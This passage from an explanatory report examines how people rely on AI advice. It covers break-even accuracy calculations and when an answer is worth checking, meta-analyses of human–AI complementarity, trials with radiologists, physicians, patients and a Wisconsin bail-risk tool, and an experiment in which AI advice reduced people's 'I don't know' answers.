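In Study 1, the break-even accuracy is (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5), or about 36 per cent. In the Study 3 group that received pay and feedback, it is (64.2 − 45.5) ÷ (81.0 − 45.5), or about 53 per cent, because people who do better alone need more accurate advice to benefit from it.

The first figure is surprisingly low. By these figures, an assistant that was right 40 per cent of the time would still have helped participants a little, even though it would have been less accurate than they were. This is because they followed its right answers more often than its wrong ones. If they had followed both equally often, the break-even point would have equalled their unaided accuracy. Instead, it was about ten percentage points lower in Study 1 and between eleven and twelve points lower in both groups of Study 3.

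These estimates are rough. The unaided baseline in Study 3 comes from one puzzle per person, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 57.7 to 70.7 per cent. Because of that uncertainty alone, the break-even point for the paid group could be between 34 and 71 per cent. The range for Study 1 is 28 to 45 per cent.

The same arithmetic shows that advice can produce substantial augmentation without complementarity. If the assistant in Study 1 had been right 96 per cent of the time, as Hagendorff's team found ChatGPT was on similar puzzles, participants would have averaged about 69 per cent. That is much better than they did alone but much worse than the assistant, partly because they often left the chat closed. They would have outperformed both their own unaided score and the assistant only if its accuracy had been between about 36 and 52 per cent.

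This calculation assumes that people would react to right and wrong answers in the same way however often the assistant erred, which is probably untrue. They might check a nearly always accurate assistant less and do worse on its rare mistakes, and they might stop consulting one that was usually wrong. The calculation also assumes that errors fall at random, as they did in the experiment. A real chatbot may be excellent at one subject and poor at another, and a person who knows only its average accuracy cannot tell whether it is good at the kind of question they are asking.

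Average accuracy can be even more misleading when one answer is much rarer than the other. von Felten and colleagues give the example of breast screening where 1 per cent of women have cancer. The scan detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women, so it is right about 90 per cent of the time overall. Yet only about 7 per cent of the women who test positive have cancer. A doctor who told every woman that she was healthy would be right 99 per cent of the time but miss every cancer.

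The doctor's score is misleading because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. The break-even formula can also account for how much harm each error does. In Study 1, right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. If each mistake the assistant caused were five times as harmful as each one it prevented, it would need to be right about 74 per cent of the time, instead of 36, before people were better off having it.

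### When an answer is worth checking

Someone who already has an answer from an AI must decide whether to check it. A check is worth making when

chance of an AI error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of the check.

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa, and it says no. She thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the answer is wrong, in which case she would lose a £600 flight. Checking the embassy's website would reveal the mistake 95 per cent of the time. The check is worth 0.03 × 0.95 × £600, or about £17, and it would take her five minutes, which she values at £2, so she should look at the website.

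She also has the chatbot write to a guesthouse in Japanese, which she can't read. She puts the chance of a serious error at 5 per cent and the loss it would cause at £200. Rereading the message would take ten minutes, worth £4 to her, and would catch perhaps one error in fifty, so rereading is worth only 20 pence. She should not bother, even though an error is more likely than it was with the visa. A friend who reads Japanese would catch nine errors in ten, so asking him is worth £9, and she should ask him if the favour costs her less than that.

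Some of the apparent surrender in Shaw and Nave's experiments may have been reasonable by this rule. Participants in the paid group earned 20 cents for each right answer, not counting the lottery. Suppose one participant believed that ChatGPT got such puzzles wrong once in 20 times, and that ten seconds of checking would catch nine in ten mistakes. She would then expect checking to earn her 0.9 cents on average, less than the 3.3 cents that ten seconds are worth at $12 an hour. The assistant was actually wrong about half the time, so checking was worth 9 cents. Not checking would still have been reasonable given her mistaken belief about the assistant's accuracy.

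People seem to judge roughly whether the stakes justify the effort of checking AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites research in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI for higher-stakes tasks, such as an email to a boss, than for judging the mood of a tweet.

The rule omits two effects of checking. A check can go wrong and lead someone to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and this risk should count against checking. Checking also helps the user learn how reliable the AI is, which improves later decisions, so the first few checks on an unfamiliar system are probably more useful than the rule suggests. A user who never checks has no good way to estimate the chance of an error.

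### Should an expert's view replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who decides to trust an answer should still give any weight to her own opinion.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argued that an authority's belief should sometimes replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. She adapted this *preemption* view from Joseph Raz, who had argued that a legitimate political authority's orders replace people's own reasons for acting. On her view, if a patient judges conscientiously that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing her doctor than by working the matter out herself, the doctor's belief replaces her own reasons for and against the diagnosis.

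Track records give one reason to follow a more accurate adviser. If a doctor is right more often than his patient, and she overrules him whenever her own reasons seem strong enough, she may well end up right less often than he is. In the earlier example, someone who always followed the 80 per cent accurate AI would have been right 80 per cent of the time, while someone who used their own judgement, with modest success, was right 79.8 per cent of the time.

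However, the argument depends on how good that judgement is. The same person would have beaten the AI by holding firm slightly more often when they were right. The argument therefore supports preemption only if people can seldom pick out the cases where they know better. Experiments can test whether this is true, and the answer may vary from task to task.

Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against an expert who says something outrageous. If the expert's word has replaced all of a person's own reasons, she has no way to recognise that the claim is absurd. Lackey would have her treat the expert as an adviser, whose testimony is strong evidence but only part of the evidence. A defender of preemption can answer that the person's own reasons still bear on whether the expert is an authority at all, and that an expert who says something outrageous enough loses that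 standing.

These two positions can lead to the same decision, as the bat-and-ball puzzle shows. Suppose someone thinks ChatGPT is better at arithmetic than she is. It tells her the ball costs ten cents, but she notices that the two prices would then add up to $1.20 instead of $1.10. On Lackey's view, her sum counts directly against the answer. The defender of preemption would have her use the sum to doubt ChatGPT's authority on this puzzle. On both views she should reject the answer, but only if she did the sum, and neither view determines how often she should check.

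Christoph Jäger also objected that preemption suits people who want true beliefs but not people who want to understand. A student who replaces her own reasons with a teacher's conclusion may be right without knowing why. If she wants to understand, a source that lets her follow its reasoning is more useful than an equally accurate one that only gives the answer.

Preemption justifies unchecked deference only if a person has already judged the source to be more reliable than they are on the kind of question at hand. The woman with the railcard had grounds for such a judgement about the chatbot's arithmetic, but not about its advice on other subjects. Someone who surrenders without noticing, as Shaw and Nave think people may, has made no such judgement. Zagzebski also had in mind human authorities, who can themselves be conscientious about the truth. Chatbot users have to rely instead on the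 chatbot's record and on what they know about how its developers built and tested it.

### Pooled results from experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known meta-analysis of experiments on how well people judge AI advice. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it mostly concerns systems older than today's chatbots. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

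To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. For augmentation, *g* was 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. For complementarity, *g* was −0.23, which means that people with AI did worse than whichever of the two had done better alone. Part of that shortfall may be an artefact. When people and an AI are about equally good, luck helps to decide which scores higher in an experiment, and using the higher score makes the standard for comparison a little too high.

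The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, people and AI together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, people working with it did considerably worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though still considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.74).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy.

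| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The figures fit this. If we treat both tasks as having two options and assume independent errors, people correctly settled about 60 per cent of their disagreements with the AI on the hotel reviews, compared with 69 per cent if they had always followed it. On the birds, they correctly settled 86 per cent, compared with 61 per cent if they had always kept their own answer.

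But the general pattern could arise even if people judged advice equally well in both situations, because a tendency to keep one's first answer does less harm when that answer is more likely to be right than the AI's. Someone with a relative AI reliance of 0.5 and a relative self-reliance of 0.8 has this tendency. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their final accuracy is 82.2 per cent, higher than either alone. If the two starting accuracies are swapped, their final accuracy is 79.2 per cent, slightly below the AI's 80 per cent.

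People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They did slightly better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks and the gain could have been due to chance. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

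In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. They found a small gain over the better of the two working alone, but it was again too uncertain to rely on. The negative average therefore applies to the arrangement in which the person and the AI both tackle the whole problem, and we can't infer from it what other arrangements might achieve.

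### Newer evidence

The 2024 analysis recommended generative AI for creative tasks as a promising direction. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI alone. AI agents found and read the studies and extracted the numbers, and the system will update the results as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers and has almost no overlap with the earlier set.

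The overall pattern was the same. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments but remains negative. So far, better AI has not brought complementarity on average. A more capable AI also makes complementarity harder to achieve, because people have to add something to a system that may already outperform them.

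In the newer analysis, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed more augmentation than those without, whereas the earlier analysis had found no significant difference. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both measures. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas for future experiments, because studies that differ in one feature usually differ in others, and because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

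There are also reasons to be cautious about the positive figure. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard test for missing studies found none. The average includes measures of speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so it doesn't show that people's decisions were more often correct. The AI agents may also have misread papers. An agent from another developer agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes from 30 sampled papers. However, the researchers did the human checks themselves, and those checks were small.

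One challenge to the negative result concerns how researchers set up their experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. They found that participants typically answered about 30 questions in one session, without practice or feedback on the correct answers, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was better than they were. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

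Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. Complementarity tended to be slightly positive with feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly negative without it (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also gave explanations (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). A plausible reason is that people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out which answers were right.

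The positive figure comes from 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the papers varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may simply have had more suitable tasks. The reanalysis is therefore better evidence that researchers have neglected learning than that feedback produces complementarity.

Berger and colleagues also point to studies in which researchers collect human and AI judgements separately and combine them statistically. Complementarity is well documented in these studies. People often have knowledge that the AI lacks, but they may not know when to use it.

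### Which error is more common

The trivia teams that Gor and colleagues studied under-relied on their AI agents more often than they over-relied. This may not be true elsewhere, because the balance depends on both how accurate the AI is and how people behave.

In the first worked example, when the person and the AI disagreed, the person rejected 30 per cent of the right advice and accepted 50 per cent of the wrong advice, so they seem more prone to over-reliance. But in 100 cases they made about as many errors of each kind, 7.2 of under-reliance and 7 of over-reliance, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time and nothing else changed, the person would make about 8.6 errors of under-reliance and 1.8 of over-reliance. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that the person distrusted AI, even though they still accepted half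 of its wrong advice.

Over-reliance can do more harm than under-reliance when the AI is often wrong. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people lost more right answers by following wrong advice than by rejecting right advice. But if not opening the chat also counts as under-reliance, then under-reliance was the more common error in that study too.

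## What happens when doctors, judges and officials use AI advice

Many of the experiments described so far gave students or lay people tasks that affected nobody else. Radiologists and judges have years of training, and often have information that the AI lacks. This should make them harder to mislead, but it also gives them more reasons to ignore good advice. Researchers have found that medical professionals sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes ignore good advice, but AI support has done well in a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 100,000 women.

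### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system that did not in fact exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

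| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

The last column combines the other two, on the assumption that both refer to the 40 later scans. The suggestions were right for 70 per cent of those scans, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as someone who copied every suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that exaggerated the danger. All three groups also rejected about one in five of the correct suggestions.

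Nobody rated the scans without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI and did not test a product in use.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that does have an unaided baseline. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers working alone rated the scan as unremarkable 63.3 per cent of the time, but this fell to 23.3 per cent when they saw the AI's findings. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent, and for very experienced readers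 it stayed at 63.3 per cent. Each group contributed only 30 readings in each condition, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did seem to be affected.

### A chatbot with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included practice in judging its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual sources. Half the physicians had access to accurate recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

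About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9 per cent with accurate recommendations and 73.3 per cent with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with accurate recommendations and 76.1 per cent with flawed ones.

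These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, roughly 28 points.

No group in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the difference could have arisen because the second group lacked good advice on three cases, because bad advice led them away from diagnoses they would have reached alone, or both. The physicians would have been better off without AI only if bad advice had misled them.

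Experiments that also measure how clinicians perform without AI suggest that bad advice makes them less accurate. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time on their own, but about 62 per cent when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by about three percentage points.

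*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a similar result from 223 healthcare professionals, whose accuracy fell below their baseline after incorrect AI advice. It also reports that correct advice made accurate decisions ten times as likely. That figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 per cent or less.

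A later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the set-up with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors, this time for all participants. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating produced by three AI models from different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. The trial shows that the harm from wrong advice is partly avoidable, though the warnings gave physicians three other models' assessments of the advice as well as a prompt to think harder.

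As in Shaw and Nave's studies, the researchers set the chatbot's error rate, so these experiments can't show whether doctors gain or lose from using one in their everyday work.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly alone and 82.6 per cent with a language model. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to the correct answer 64.3 per cent of the time (relative AI reliance). When they were right and the model contradicted them, they kept their answer 64.6 per cent of the time (relative self-reliance). Their accuracy still rose overall, presumably because the model was usually right when the two disagreed.

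### AI as a sorter of mammograms

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in routine breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas. The researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

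If the AI wrongly treats a scan as low-risk, only one person looks at it, perhaps less closely, and the likely result is an error of omission. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last round.

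HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports an interval cancer rate of 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women against 93. The trial established that the AI arrangement was *non-inferior*, meaning that the researchers could rule out its being worse than double reading by more than a preset margin. It did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because a difference of 11 could easily be chance.

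The evidence of a benefit is stronger for other outcomes. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers and standard screening 73.8 per cent, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer, according to the clinical reference service epocrates, so the gain did not come from recalling more healthy women. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses of the trial, which found that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent and raised the number of cancers detected by 29 per cent.

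The benefit of the extra detections to the women is less clear. Based on the published percentages, screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have gone undetected for the following two years. Some would have been larger and harder to treat when they were found. Others may have been growing too slowly to do any harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. ICT&health's headline claim that AI led to fewer aggressive cancers is based on a subset of the interval cancers, so the numbers behind it are even smaller.

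MASAI compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show whether the extra detections came from the sorting or from the help with detection. It also did not measure how often radiologists accepted wrong advice. They may have been as suggestible as those in the mammography experiment but used software that made fewer mistakes.

### Good advice that goes unused

Physicians can also gain little from having access to an accurate AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, describes a late 2023 trial in which 50 American physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine worked through written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.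 GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

The physicians would have done much better if they had handed in GPT-4's answers. But the researchers wrote the prompts for the GPT-4-only condition and included each case in full, whereas the physicians had to decide what to ask. The gap may therefore reflect weak prompting as well as reluctance to accept correct advice. The researchers compared only final scores, so they can't separate the two causes.

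In a second trial, Goh's team asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients' care, including what to do next and what to discuss with the patient. This time GPT-4 helped. Physicians who had it scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. But *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, points out that physicians with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone, which makes this another case of augmentation without complementarity. No trial has directly tested whether AI helps more with management than with diagnosis.

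*AI Consilium* also cites reviews from 2026 that pool many such trials. On average, clinicians with a language model made better diagnoses than clinicians without one. The benefit varied widely with the model and the type of case, and the reviews found a substantial risk that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

Beginners may gain the most from AI advice, because a student who has no idea what is wrong with a patient has no competing answer to defend. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without. In one case, none of the unaided students recognised granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, but 85.3 per cent of those with the model did.

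Nikhil Agarwal and his co-authors looked more closely at why specialists fail to benefit from AI advice. In an experiment first reported in 2023, they asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

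Agarwal's team compared the radiologists' judgements with those of an ideal reasoner who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. The radiologists under-relied on the AI, giving its prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the prediction as though it were independent of what they had already seen. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow on a lung and thinks pneumonia is fairly likely, and the AI then reports the same. The radiologist should become only a little more confident, because the AI has looked at the same shadow and may be misreading it in the same way.

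The two mistakes partly offset each other when the AI and the radiologist agree, but not when they disagree. Agarwal and his co-authors concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have a radiologist decide with the AI's help. The MASAI arrangement was a partial step towards this, because the AI mainly determined how much human attention each scan received, though a radiologist still read every scan.

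Patients have more trouble than doctors using AI advice. In a trial published by Andrew Bean and colleagues in 2026, 1,298 members of the British public read descriptions of medical problems and said what might be wrong and whether to see a doctor, call an ambulance or stay at home. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever source they would normally choose, such as a search engine. Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and they were no better than the control group at this or at choosing what to do.

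Both the users and the models contributed to the errors. People often left out details that the model needed, and their final answers often omitted relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. The three models, among them GPT-4o, are now well behind the best available, and a newer chatbot might ask better questions. But a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily help, because the older ones already had the medical knowledge.

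*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six language models on simulated patients. The models made diagnoses about as accurately through conversation as when they received all the facts at once, but their accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patients had cognitive biases. If real patients affect chatbots in the same way, someone already convinced that a chest pain is indigestion might get worse advice and then follow it.

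### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge must decide soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a promise to return (a "signature bond") or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring system much simpler than a chatbot, estimates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

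In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a trial that randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's output. They had to account for the fact that a judge's mistake is visible when someone who was released commits a crime, but not when the judge requires bail from someone who would have behaved well without it.

Randomisation provides a way round this. Call it an error if the judge releases someone who goes on to misbehave, or requires bail from someone who would not have. The share of people who would have behaved but had to post bail equals the share who had to post bail, minus those among them who would have misbehaved. That last group consists of everyone who would misbehave if released, minus those whom the judge did release. The overall error rate is therefore

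2 × P(released and misbehaved) + P(cash bail) − P(would misbehave if released).

Researchers can count the first two terms in court records. They can't observe the third, but it should be the same in both groups because cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a PSA recommendation. The third term therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

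The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues publish show how the PSA's advice affected the judge.

| | PSA recommended a signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the PSA required cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 149 of 344 (43%) |
| Judge with the PSA required cash bail | 70 of 613 (11%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

The judge moved towards the recommendation in both directions, and agreement with it rose from about 70 to 75 per cent. The share of people who had to post bail stayed at about 25 per cent. The judge's error rate did not change significantly for any of the three outcomes.

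The judge still went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases. This was probably sensible, even though it looks like under-reliance. Following the PSA automatically would have meant requiring bail from considerably more people who didn't need it. The researchers could only put bounds on the PSA's error rate, since nobody in the trial followed it automatically, but for new violent crime it was clearly higher than the judge's. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and its decisions were again harsher and less accurate than the judge's.

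Whether the judge or the PSA is better also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the PSA if demanding bail unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. Below that ratio, the data do not favour either, so the trial cannot show which is better for someone who cares much more about missed hearings than about unnecessary bail.

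These results come from one county and about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found hints that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men the PSA rated as risky. In the later analysis, the PSA did not significantly change the judge's accuracy for either sex. The small effect is typical of such aids, which have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, according to *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions.

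### Officials who follow the advice they like

People can also show *selective adherence*, which means accepting a machine's advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't. An official who does this might rely on the machine no more than average but still treat one group of people worse.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants read a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly, along with other evidence that contradicted it, and decided what to do about the teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no automation bias.

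Their test is stricter than the definition of automation bias used so far, because it counts deference as bias only when people defer to a machine more than to a person. Someone who accepts any confident prediction without checking it, whether it comes from a person or a machine, would not count as biased. The finding fits the argument by critics of the System 3 proposal that deference to AI is mostly ordinary deference.

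The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to act on a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, so the algorithm did not create the prejudice, though its prediction gave people a way to justify it.

These participants were not officials, but the third experiment recruited 1,345 civil servants. It found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group from before the scandal.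 Civil servants might also be less prone to selective adherence than other people, or more careful to hide it from researchers.

In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, and trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. This tendency could protect the public from a bad recommendation, since officers would be inclined to reject one that seemed wrong to them. It could also stop a fair system from correcting an officer's prejudice. The officers who followed advice they already agreed with may not have been relying on the AI at all.

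### What separates good outcomes from bad

Researchers have directly tested whether the AI's accuracy matters, and it clearly does. In the first trial in Pakistan, they randomly assigned some physicians to receive flawed recommendations, so the errors must explain why that group did worse. But Goh's first trial and the trial with members of the public both show that an accurate AI is not enough to ensure better decisions. AI support worked well in MASAI and made no difference in the Wisconsin trial, but the accuracy of the tools may not explain the contrast, because the studies also differed in the task, the people and the AI's role.

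Agarwal's experiment tested the value of other information by giving radiologists the patient's history in some cases and withholding it in others. The Wisconsin judge may have outperformed the PSA because a judge can consider circumstances that a score based on age and criminal record leaves out. This is a guess, since the trial did not vary what the judge knew. Patients have plenty of information that a chatbot lacks, but it helps only if they know which symptoms to mention.

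Expertise reduced the effect of wrong advice in both imaging experiments. Each experiment compared radiologists within a single study, but experience was not randomly assigned, and the more experienced radiologists may differ in other ways. Expertise may also reduce the benefit of good advice. The rheumatology students gained 45 points from a language model, while the physicians in Goh's first trial gained two. Those trials used different cases and scoring methods, so the size of the difference means little.

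There is less evidence on whether people do better when they can see the AI's errors. The trial of warnings comes closest to testing this, since the ratings showed physicians which recommendations might be wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to check. Outside experiments, people learn about only some errors. A missed breast cancer is usually found eventually, though the radiologist who read the scan may not hear about it. A judge may hear about a defendant who fails to appear, but will never learn which defendants required to post bail would have come back without it.

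## Effects on confidence and on later unaided judgement

Most of the studies described so far scored decisions people made while they could see the AI's advice. Those scores can miss three other effects. People may become overconfident in an answer, they may answer when it would be better to say "I don't know", and they may learn less or judge worse once the AI is gone. These effects don't always occur together. For example, a student who copies a correct answer from a chatbot has good reason to be confident in it but may have learned nothing.

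### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments from 2026 in which all 3,132 participants could decline to answer. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people would do so. The six questions were about minor visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* (a blue Toyota Aygo). The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

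In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6 per cent. In the second, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared beside each question whether or not the participant wanted it.

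| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI must have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In Study 3 without money, wrong answers rose from 40 to 87 per cent of all questions, while "I don't know" answers fell by 30 percentage points and right answers by 17.

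Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. By that standard, people with AI answered far too often. In Study 3 they lost an average of six cents per question, while people without AI lost half a cent. Money did make people more careful. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. The researchers had predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. They found no clear sign of this in any of the three experiments.

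The researchers argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But their participants didn't know that, and neither did Shaw and Nave's participants, so trusting it may have been reasonable. Newer models would also have done better on these questions. The researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three failed on the question about Monica's car but were often right about the other details.

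The researchers acknowledge that they did not test AI that is mostly correct. If such AI reduced "I don't know" answers by the same amount, the harm would be smaller, because a person whose source is right nine times out of ten should usually answer. The remaining difficulty would be recognising when the source is wrong.

### Judging one's own performance

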